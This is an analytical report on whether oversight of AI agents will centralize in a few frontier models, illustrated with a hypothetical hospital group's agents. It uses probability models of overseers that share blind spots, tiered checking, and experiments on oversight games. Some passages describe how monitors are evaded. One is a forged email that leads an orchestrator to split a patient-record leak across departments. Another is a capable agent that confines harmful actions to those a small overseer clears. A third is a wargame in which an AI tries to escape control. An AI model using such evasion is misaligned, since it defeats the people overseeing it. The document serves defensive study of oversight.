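# Will oversight of AI agents centralize in a few frontier models?

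## What it would mean for oversight of agents to centralize

Oversight of AI agents means checking what AI systems do while they act on someone's behalf, and stopping actions that would do harm. At first, people did most of this work by approving or refusing each step. AI models now do a growing part of it, and a handful of companies make the strongest ones, called frontier models. The field uses "centralized" in several senses, so whether oversight will centralize in those few models or spread over many overseers of different make and size depends partly on the definition.

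*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines an agent as a large language model inside a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts using its tools, observes the result and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense, because it has no loop. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as a database query or an email. A check can run in the harness after the model chooses an action and before the action is carried out.

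A hypothetical hospital group has 1,000 agents, 250 each in pharmacy, billing, scheduling and IT. A pharmacy agent reads a discharge note, looks up the patient's other drugs and changes an order. A billing agent assembles a claim and sends it to an insurer. Some of the 1,000 are orchestrators, agents that divide a task, assign the parts to other agents and collect the results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that produces a financial report by sending a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, then writing the summary itself. An overseer, by contrast, is a model that checks an agent's actions or reasoning and can allow, block, flag or escalate them. Escalating means passing a doubtful case to a stronger overseer or to a person.

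### Why people stopped approving each action

In the older practice, called "human in the loop", the agent pauses before a consequential step and a person approves or rejects it. A person may manage this for one agent but not for hundreds, according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), and the task then becomes deciding which agents deserve attention. If each of the hospital group's agents takes one consequential action every five minutes, 12,000 requests for approval arrive every hour. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each gets through 120 an hour, so the group would need a hundred reviewers working without a break. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that such a cost can defeat the purpose of having autonomous agents.

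Reviewers who click through prompt after prompt also stop reading them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue." Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 percent of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's overseer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

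Anthropic sells both the agent and the overseer. The testers also worked in an environment where a bad approval could not harm anything of their own, so people guarding their own systems may do better. The company's usage data slightly support this. Users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that people still use their judgment when decisions are large and infrequent.

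Mitchell and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same fatigue. They would redesign the work around the reviewer by planning pauses at important points, rotating staff and having them practice to maintain their skills. Their proposal rests on what Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. This also applies when models do the routine checking and people handle the rest. A pharmacist who never reviews routine orders will be worse at judging the unusual one that a model escalates.

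Institutions have moved more slowly than practice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that they rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow effective oversight by natural persons. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a chain of delegating agents produces intermediate outputs that are not individually shown to a person.

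### Giving out work and checking it

Much of the writing on agent teams uses "centralized" for something other than oversight. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts teams into four structures. In a centralized team, one agent directs all the others and collects their results. In a hierarchical team, control passes down through several levels. Agents in a decentralized team negotiate as peers, and agents with a shared message pool coordinate by reading and posting messages there. These structures describe who hands work to whom, but they don't specify who may stop an action.

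*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that separated coordinating agents from checking their work. The paper reports that 1,000 agents, all running one model, wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent split the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. A classifier vetted each command and file change before it took effect, and a separate offline monitor reviewed everything the agents did.

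A practical reason for such a separation is that a helper agent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so any task the orchestrator invents looks authorized to the helper. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for checking a task when it is delegated, while an overseer can still compare it with what the user asked for.

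An orchestrator can also break a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose a forged email misleads the hospital's orchestrator, which then asks a scheduling agent for patients' names, a pharmacy agent for their drug lists and a billing agent for their addresses. Each request looks routine, but together they leak patient records. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that a monitor which watches each agent alone will miss this kind of misuse.

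The difference between assigning work and checking it is greater across firms than within one. Every hospital group in a country could run its own orchestrator with its own instructions, so the assignment of work would not be centralized. Yet all the orchestrators and overseers could still be copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of copies, and lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers. If the model misreads one kind of drug order, every hospital has the same flaw in both the agent that writes the order and the overseer that checks it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) raises the same worry about supervisor models that inherit the biases of the agents they monitor.

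### Four levels of concentration

The most obvious level is the model that judges. When one model judges every action, each of its blind spots applies everywhere.

One company can own several models, so a count of models may overstate how many independent parties do the checking. The company sets the price, can change or withdraw a model, and controls what outsiders may see. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four things that oversight can examine: a model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes), its written reasoning, its actions in the world, and its messages to other agents. Only the developer of a closed model has its activations, and often only the developer has its full written reasoning, so an outside overseer has to work mostly from actions and messages.

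Separately, the operator of the platform on which agents run decides which overseer can intercept their actions. The platform is the cloud service or software suite that carries the agents' tool calls and keeps the logs. An overseer can monitor only the systems its deployer controls. When a hospital's billing agent negotiates with an insurer's agent, the hospital's overseer can read the messages that arrive but cannot see how the insurer's agent produced them. Reid and colleagues classify whole systems of agents by how far this control extends, from one organization that governs every agent, through several organizations under agreed rules, to the open internet, where no central authority governs.

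Someone also has to write the overseer's rules on which actions to block, which data to treat as confidential and who can give permission. For Claude Code, Anthropic writes a fixed template that governs how the overseer interprets actions and consent. The customer adjusts three slots, for what it trusts, what to block and what to exempt. A regulator, a standards body or the hospital's own safety board could write such rules too. If overseers from rival companies all used the same rulebook, they would all share any gap in it.

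Oversight can centralize at one of these levels while decentralizing at another. A law that required every hospital to hire an independent overseer might spread ownership but concentrate rule-writing by prescribing one set of rules. A good open-weight overseer, whose parameters anyone can download and run, could let hundreds of hospitals oversee agents on their own machines under their own policies, but they would all depend on the same model.

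### One hospital group, four arrangements

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. It is 10,000 for a single supplier and near zero for many tiny ones. One can calculate the index for the hospital group at each level. Below, the shares for models and companies are shares of final decisions about agents' actions, with each decision credited equally to the members of a panel. The shares for platforms and rule writers are shares of agents.

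| Arrangement | Model that judges | Company that owns it | Platform | Rule writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier overseer from the agents' developer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Guard model with a frontier model above it | 9,608 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Three overseers from three developers | 3,333 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A separate overseer in each department | 6,250 | 6,250 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

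**One frontier overseer.** The group buys one overseer for all 1,000 agents from the agents' developer and runs it on the developer's platform, under the developer's rules, so oversight is centralized at every level. An overseer with access to the logs of all four departments could notice three requests that together make up a patient record, and the developer can give it the agents' full reasoning. However, the agents and the overseer may fail on the same cases.

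**A guard model with a frontier model above it.** A guard model is a small model trained for one checking task. In this example, it comes from the same developer as the frontier overseer, clears 98 of every 100 actions and escalates the other two. Of 12,000 actions an hour, 240 reach the frontier overseer, few enough for a slow and expensive model to review. Oversight is as centralized at the company level as before. At the model level, the result depends on which decisions are counted. If all final decisions count, the guard model makes 98 percent of them, which gives a concentration index of 9,608. If only doubtful cases count, the frontier overseer decides all of them, which gives 10,000. Both figures are close to the maximum even though they refer to different models, because the index measures how concentrated decisions are, not which model makes them. The frontier overseer also doesn't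 decide every case that matters, because it never sees a harmful action that the guard model clears.

A group might have three overseers from three developers judge every action, with any of them able to block it. If the group reaches all three through one cloud platform and gives them a single policy of its own, the models and their ownership are fairly dispersed, but the platform and rules are still centralized. An outage on the platform would stop all three overseers at once.

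Three overseers may also catch fewer harmful actions than three independent ones would. The effective number of overseers is the number of independent overseers that would together miss the same share of harmful actions as the actual group. For three overseers, this number is three if their errors are independent, and it falls as their errors become more alike, reaching one if they always miss the same actions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found that they supplied about two independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models supplied about three and a half. Both studies used a related statistic and had the models judge texts rather than supervise agents, so their figures can't be applied directly to the hospital. They still give good reason not to judge oversight by the number of suppliers alone.

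**A separate overseer in each department.** Pharmacy, billing, scheduling and IT each choose their own software platform, overseer and rules. This is the most decentralized hospital of all at the levels of platform and rules, but pharmacy, billing and scheduling happen to have bought products that run on the same frontier model. Only IT's product runs on a different one. Shares of 75 and 25 percent give a concentration index of 6,250, nearly twice the figure for the three-developer panel.

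The departments also cannot see one another's logs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, a company with 45 customer-service agents in three areas and a separate monitoring team for each, in which behaviour that looks normal in every area can form a pattern that no team can detect. Names, drug lists and addresses would leave the hospital through three departments, and no overseer would have grounds to object.

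The table describes one hospital group, and the figures can differ for a whole country. A policy the hospital wrote itself and a developer's rules both appear as 10,000, although the policy applies only to that hospital and the rules apply to all the developer's customers. If every group hired the same three developers, each hospital would have a diverse panel, but three companies would oversee all the hospitals.

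### The possible answers

Those who expect oversight to centralize can point out that frontier models are strong and easy to copy, and that developers can see more of their own agents' reasoning than outsiders can. They can also argue that common rules need a common system to enforce them. Tomašev and colleagues agree, but warn that anyone who captured that system could disable the safeguards or turn them into a weapon.

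Oversight could instead spread across many models. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and that businesses often settle for cheaper models that are good enough. Their argument is about agents, and it applies to overseers only if most checks are easy. Demand for independent overseers could also spread oversight. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* calls for diverse oversight signals and separate authority among supervisors, and customers or regulators who agreed would have a reason to seek out overseers that make different mistakes from one another.

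Oversight could centralize at some levels and not at others. Many cheap overseers might approve ordinary actions while a few frontier models decide the doubtful ones. Or hospitals and regulators might keep control of the rules while two or three companies supply the models that apply them. A single figure for how concentrated oversight is would then mean little, since concentration could rise among the models that decide hard cases while falling among those that approve easy ones.

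## Formal models of shared failure and of tiered checking

People who want several overseers usually hope that one will catch what another misses. How often that happens depends on how alike their mistakes are, and a fairly simple probability model can quantify this. Similar arithmetic applies to overseers that work in tiers, but gives a different answer.

### Three overseers that each miss 10 percent

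Any of the three overseers on the hospital's panel can block an action. If each has a miss rate of 10 percent and the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Hiring three different developers does not make their overseers' misses independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, which models programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and a hard input tends to make several programs fail at once. They proved that the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Overseers would likewise miss independently only if, for example, a command to delete the pharmacy database were as easy to miss as a leak spread over three routine requests.

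In this kind of model, each harmful action has its own chance, p, of getting past an overseer. One overseer's miss rate is the average of p, and the joint miss rate of three overseers is the average of p³. If p is 2 percent for half of harmful actions and 18 percent for the rest, each overseer misses 10 percent of them, and all three miss the same action 0.29 percent of the time. That is almost three times the 0.1 percent expected from independent overseers, and nearly all of these joint misses are actions with the 18 percent chance.

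To calculate a joint miss rate from the correlation between overseers, one has to assume how p varies. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and leads to what statisticians call the beta-binomial model. The average of p is a/(a + b). The correlation between two overseers' misses is r = 1/(a + b + 1), which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for overseers that always miss the same actions. Three overseers jointly miss this share of harmful actions:

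a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2)

At r = 0.2, a + b is 4, and the 10 percent miss rate makes a equal to 0.4. The product is 0.4/4 × 1.4/5 × 2.4/6, which is 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.0112, or about 1.1 percent. The first overseer misses 10 percent of harmful actions. The second misses 28 percent of those, because an action that got past the first is probably hard to catch. The third misses 40 percent of what remains. At r = 0.5, a + b is 1 and a is 0.1, so the product is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.0385, or about 3.9 percent.

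The effective number of overseers, n, is the value for which 0.1 to the power n equals the joint miss rate. At r = 0.2, this gives n = log(0.0112)/log(0.1) = 1.95. At r = 0.5, n is 1.41. The same calculation works for a panel of ten.

| Correlation r | Joint miss rate of three | Effective number | Joint miss rate of ten | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.00000001% | 10 |
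| 0.2 | 1.1% | 1.95 | 0.04% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 1.41 | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |

Ten overseers with a correlation of 0.5 let more harm through than three with a correlation of 0.2. A hospital that can afford more checking may therefore do better to add a different kind of overseer than several similar ones.

Kohli's figure of "two independent votes" for nine models comes from a related formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k judges. It measures how much information a set of votes carries, and it cannot exceed 1/r however many judges vote. For three overseers, it gives 2.14 at r = 0.2 and 1.5 at r = 0.5, close to the figures above.

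Kohli's data can also be used to check the beta-binomial model. The nine judges were wrong on an average of 32 percent of 1,000 texts, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. From those two numbers alone, the model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 47 texts and right on about 288, compared with the 51 and 290 that Kohli counted.

### One stronger overseer instead

A hospital could instead buy one frontier overseer that misses only 3 percent. To find where it does better than the panel, write the joint miss rate in terms of r and set it equal to 0.03:

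0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9r) × (0.1 + 1.9r)/(1 + r) = 0.03

This simplifies to 1.71r² − 0.02r − 0.29 = 0, whose positive solution is r = 0.418. Above a correlation of about 0.42, the single frontier overseer misses less than the panel. The correlations measured so far, in models that judge texts, are mostly lower, with Kohli's average of 0.39 near the top of the range. But the threshold depends heavily on the frontier overseer's miss rate, and falls to about 0.18 if that rate is only 1 percent.

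A panel's error rates also depend on how it combines its verdicts. Letting any overseer block an action keeps misses low but raises false alarms. If each overseer wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless actions, a panel of three independent overseers wrongly blocks 5.9 percent. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to 0.12 percent, but the panel then misses 2.8 percent of harmful actions if the overseers are independent and 6.2 percent at r = 0.2. A majority-vote panel can thus miss more harmful actions than its best member would alone. Under the any-can-block rule, adding an overseer never increases misses, so for a hospital that already has a frontier overseer, the only downsides of adding a weaker one are expense and inconvenience.

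The correlation is also a rather crude summary. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single number could capture how programs fail together, and a variation on the example supports their doubt. Suppose that 2.2 percent of harmful actions always get past every overseer, and that each overseer independently misses 8 percent of the rest. The individual miss rate is still 10 percent and the correlation is still 0.2, but the joint miss rate of three overseers is 2.2 percent, twice the beta-binomial figure. It stays at 2.2 percent with ten overseers or a hundred. Whether overseers share a complete blind spot is therefore more important than their average correlation, and harder to measure.

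### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a vote among the versions decides the output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters ran every program on a million random tests.

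Twenty-three of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 127 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. The common faults involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

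Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objects that they misdescribed it. The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may be worth less than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not claim that it is worthless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students, and its results support both parts of that conclusion. Five coding tools running 23 models were given the same specification, and 48 of their programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different companies, in different programming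 languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failed tests from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed about 416 tests on average and at most 419. Voting removed errors that only one program made, including one program's 10,469 failures, but had almost no effect on the shared error. Most of the faulty programs had computed a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

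Some of the failures come from an ambiguity in the specification. The policy that overseers enforce can be ambiguous in the same way. If a hospital's policy doesn't say whether a drug list without a name on it is confidential, three excellent overseers may all allow its release.

One can also seek diversity deliberately. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods, and showed that such differences make simultaneous failure less likely. Suppose half of harmful actions are leaks and half are destructive commands. One overseer misses 2 percent of leaks and 18 percent of destructive commands, and another has the opposite strengths. Each misses 10 percent overall, but together they miss only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 percent, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Two overseers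 with the same strengths would miss 1.64 percent. This favours combining overseers with different purposes or different information, such as one that reads an agent's reasoning and one that sees only its actions.

Both experiments used random inputs, but an attacker can keep trying. If an attacker makes 100 different attempts, each like a random harmful action, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10 percent against three independent overseers, about 68 percent against three with a correlation of 0.2, and about 95 percent against the frontier overseer that misses 3 percent. Persistent attackers therefore strengthen the case for a panel, unless someone notices the blocked attempts and shuts the attacker out. An attacker who already knows of a shared blind spot needs only one attempt against any of these setups.

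A hospital will also find it hard to verify how independent its overseers are. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded in *Modelling software design diversity*, after 15 years of research on the subject, that diversity brings some gain, that experts disagree about how much, and that the degree of dependence in a particular system is difficult to assess. To show with 95 percent confidence that a panel's joint miss rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 harmful actions with no joint misses, and those actions have to resemble the attacks the hospital will face.

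### A hundred firms with one overseer

When many firms use the same overseer, the number of firms whose oversight fails at once matters as well as the average number of failures. Suppose each of 100 firms has an overseer that fails on 1 percent of days. On average, oversight fails at one firm a day, whether or not the firms share an overseer.

The pattern of failures is very different, though. With independent overseers, at least one firm fails on 63 percent of days, but ten or more fail on the same day less than once in ten million days. With one shared overseer, no firm fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 100 fail on the remaining day. Sharing is better if every failure does the same harm and one repair can fix them all. It is much worse if firms depend on one another in an emergency, as hospitals do when they take each other's patients.

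A firm choosing an overseer has little reason to consider the added harm when many firms are breached at once. Suppose a new attack reaches 100 firms. If each firm has its own overseer, each overseer independently misses the attack with 5 percent probability. A shared frontier overseer would miss it with 3 percent probability, so every firm that counts only its own losses prefers the shared one. If all the firms switch, the expected number of breaches falls from five to three. But if total harm equals the square of the number of firms breached at once, expected harm rises from about 30 units to 300 (0.03 × 100²).

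Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a better algorithm can lower even the average quality of decisions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

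If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses later has to take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had used a separate ranking, it might have found someone better whom the algorithm ranked too low. The theorem is that, however accurate human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people in total if both used human evaluators.

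The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second. Second, the later firm must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions, but under another, called Plackett-Luce, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and one type of error, a firm does better by copying an equally accurate competitor's ranking.

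The losses in their examples are small. Total value falls by about 4 percent in one example, and in another, which has three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a limit on the loss for any number of firms in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. If no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly, the best possible total is at most twice the total firms get when each pursues its own interest. Without the condition on rankings, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

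These results apply only partly to overseers. In the hiring model, one firm's choice removes a candidate from the other's pool. One hospital's decision to block an action doesn't use up anything another hospital needs, so the mechanism behind the theorem is missing. The conflict between a firm's interest and everyone's carries over, but for overseers it comes from joint failures. The reassuring limit of two doesn't apply either, because it concerns the total value of the people hired, not the harm from many simultaneous failures. Its condition on rankings would also be doubtful for an overseer under attack, because attackers look for the cases it gets wrong.

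### Training models to make different mistakes

If similar training causes shared mistakes, perhaps better training could prevent them. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one set of data can train several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same input. They distinguish joint errors caused by unlucky random choices during training from those caused by gaps in the data. Training again with new random choices may well correct the first kind. But if the data lack an important kind of case, every model trained on them is likely to have the same gap.

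For errors due to random choices, the paper gives a guarantee that applies to stable training methods. A method is stable if, with the random choices held fixed, a new sample of data changes the trained model's answer on a given input with probability at most ρ. Suppose the chance that one trained model gets that input wrong is q, which is below one half. Then, for at least a 1 − √ρ share of possible data sets, the chance that k models trained on the same data all get it wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

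With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. That is much weaker than the 0.1 percent for independent models, and it may not hold for up to 10 percent of data sets. A smaller ρ lowers both the limit and that share of data sets, but requires far more data. Training the three models on separate samples would give the 0.1 percent limit, and Cohen and colleagues advise doing so unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

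Retraining cannot make up for missing data. If a type of attack accounts for 0.1 percent of cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. The developer needs about 7,000 cases to bring that chance below 0.1 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, reducing the joint error to γ requires an amount of data that grows with log(1/γ), however many models the developer trains.

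The paper also considers models fine-tuned from the same base model. Many developers would make specialized overseers this way. Suppose overseers built on half of the possible base models miss some action 2 percent of the time, and overseers built on the other half miss it 18 percent of the time. Three overseers built on three independent base models all miss the action 0.1 percent of the time. Sharing one base model raises this to 0.29 percent, for the same reason that hard actions raised it earlier.

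The theorems cover yes-or-no classification in which the right answer is fixed and the cases resemble the training data. But overseers often have to judge whether a user would have consented to an action, and attackers change their methods once a model is in use. The theorems are therefore more useful for identifying where diversity has to come from, which is separate data and separate base models, than for estimating how safe a particular panel would be.

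### Checking in tiers

Tiered checking saves money by checking most actions only once, whereas a panel checks every action several times. Suppose a small overseer costs 1 unit per action and a frontier overseer costs 20. If the small overseer checks everything and escalates 5 percent, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per action, a tenth of the cost of sending everything to the frontier overseer. Tiers remain cheaper than using the frontier overseer alone until the small overseer escalates 95 percent of actions.

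This saving comes with more missed harm. If the small overseer escalates 90 percent of harmful actions and the frontier overseer blocks 97 percent of those, the system stops 87.3 percent of harmful actions (0.90 × 0.97). The catch rates multiply because both overseers have to recognize the harm for the action to be blocked, whereas in a panel where any overseer can block, the miss rates multiply, so adding overseers reduces misses.

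If 12 of the hospital group's 12,000 actions an hour are harmful, the small overseer escalates 600 actions, including about 10.8 of the harmful ones. The frontier overseer stops about 10.5 of those. Roughly 1.5 harmful actions an hour get through, about 1.2 of them because the small overseer didn't escalate them. If the frontier overseer checked everything, 0.36 an hour would get through.

Multiplying the catch rates assumes that the frontier overseer does equally well on the cases the small one escalates and on those it clears. It probably does better on the escalated ones, since even the small overseer detected a problem in them. But this has little effect on the system's catch rate, which is 90 percent if the small overseer clears every action the frontier overseer would miss, and 87 percent if there is no such overlap. Correlated mistakes, which greatly weaken a panel, therefore slightly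 help a tiered system. Even a perfect frontier overseer could not raise the catch rate above 90 percent.

Extra spending therefore helps most at the lowest tier. Suppose the hospital uses three small overseers, each with a 10 percent miss rate and a correlation of 0.2, and escalates whatever any of them flags. Together they pass on 98.9 percent of harmful actions. The frontier overseer catches 97 percent of those, so the system stops 95.9 percent. The small overseers escalate at most 15 percent of all actions, so the average cost is at most 3 + 0.15 × 20 = 6 units. The system stops nearly as many harmful actions as the frontier overseer would alone, for less than a third of the cost.

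Random audits are a poor substitute. Sending 5 percent of the cleared actions to the frontier overseer costs almost another unit and raises the catch rate only from 87.3 to 87.8 percent. The audits are useful because they show the hospital how often its small overseer is wrong, which it otherwise couldn't know.

All these figures treat catch rates as constants, but in practice they depend on how capable the agent is compared with its overseer. Some researchers model this relationship with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A capable agent that can observe which actions the small overseer clears could also learn to limit its harmful actions to those kinds, and the 10 percent miss rate would then climb towards 100 percent.

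In the basic two-tier system, the frontier overseer accounts for half the spending and makes every decision to block. Ten hospital groups could buy small overseers from ten suppliers and still escalate cases to the same frontier model. The initial checks would be spread across ten suppliers, but one model would make the final judgment on escalated cases, and its mistakes would be the same in all ten groups.

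Tiers don't require this. Because so few actions reach the top, a hospital could use three frontier overseers there for an average cost of 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 units. But even if those three never missed anything, the catch rate would rise only from 87.3 to 90 percent, whereas three small overseers at the bottom would raise it to 95.9 percent for at most 2 units more. So a hospital that counts only its own misses has good reason to diversify the bottom tier but little reason to diversify the top one, where its mistakes are most likely to coincide with everyone else's.

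## Experiments on whether stronger models make better overseers

An overseer that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions of a hospital's AI agent today may catch far fewer once the hospital switches to a more capable agent. If only frontier models could check frontier agents, oversight would have to concentrate in the few companies that make them, whatever customers and regulators preferred. Experiments only partly support this premise. Stronger models usually make better overseers, but how much better depends heavily on the task. A weaker model given the right records and a precise question can beat a frontier model that has neither.

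### How ability turns into oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on its own ability and on that of the model it checks. They treated oversight as a game that one of the two wins. Each model received two Elo ratings, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the model under oversight. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer's rating is E and the other model's is A, the overseer wins with probability

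1 / (1 + 10^((A − E)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 percent of the time. A 400-point lead multiplies the overseer's odds of winning by ten, so an overseer 400 points ahead wins 91 percent of the time and one 400 points behind wins 9 percent.

The formula can also show how better agents would affect the hospital's two tiers, if one treats each harmful action as a game between agent and overseer. The small overseer catches 90 percent of harmful actions, or odds of 9 to 1. If agents gain 400 points in the game and the overseers stay the same, its odds fall to 0.9 to 1 and its catch rate to 47 percent. The frontier overseer's catch rate falls from 97 to 76 percent. Together, the tiers would then stop only 36 percent of harmful actions, down from 87.3 percent. Putting the small overseer in front of the frontier one would lower the share of harmful actions stopped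 by 40 percentage points, compared with about 10 before the agents improved.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately from ratings in a particular game, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assumed that as a model's general ability g increases, its game rating follows a curve with a floor, a slope and a ceiling. Below some level g₁, the model can't really play, so its rating stays at a floor F. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating is F + α(g − g₁), so each extra point of general ability adds α points. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so more general ability doesn't raise its rating.

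One test of this prediction used a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it. Their ratings followed the predicted curve fairly well and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy.

A small model can oversee as well as a frontier model if both have reached the ceiling, the point where more ability no longer improves oversight. If it takes little ability to recognize a command that deletes a hospital's pharmacy database, a cheap model and a frontier model will both be at the ceiling, and the hospital gains nothing by paying for the stronger one. Below the ceiling, a stronger overseer is worth more, especially where oversight improves steeply with ability.

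### Four games with different slopes

Engels and colleagues then had models play four games that resemble oversight. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer decides which is right. In Mafia, a party game, five overseers try to identify one player with a secret hostile role. In Backdoor Code, a model puts a hidden fault into a program, and the overseer says whether the program contains one. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape control and a monitoring model tries to stop it, while a third model narrates and decides what happens.

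| Game | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the model under oversight | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Clear gain | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Clear gain | Smaller gain | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slight gain | Clear gain | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Clear gain | Almost none | 9.4% |

The success figures are extrapolated from fitted lines and assume the best number of intermediate overseers. The 14 models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so no pair was 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models beat the weakest overseers only a little more than half the time, so oversight succeeded far more often than the 10 percent estimated for a 400-point gap. The Debate figure makes oversight look more effective than it is, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

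In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were no harder to oversee, so an overseer that is good enough today might remain so. But stronger overseers did better in three of the four games, which gives a buyer a reason to choose the strongest one available, as OpenAI has done for its own agents. In the fourth game, Backdoor Code, the overseer's capability made almost no difference, so a frontier overseer would have added little protection. More capable models won that game more often only because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

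The experiments took place in early 2025 and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, so all the models are now old. Some of the lines may since have levelled off, and others may have steepened. Engels and colleagues could not retrain the closed models to play hostile roles, so they prompted models to play them instead. They also describe the games as simplified. The results show that the value of a stronger overseer varies by task, but they are a poor guide to how well any current model would oversee another.

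### Chains of overseers

Several small steps might bridge a gap that is too wide for one. A trusted model first checks a somewhat stronger model. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks one that is stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If both slopes equal 1, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

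[1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

G is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target, and D is how many points the overseer trails the target by in the game.

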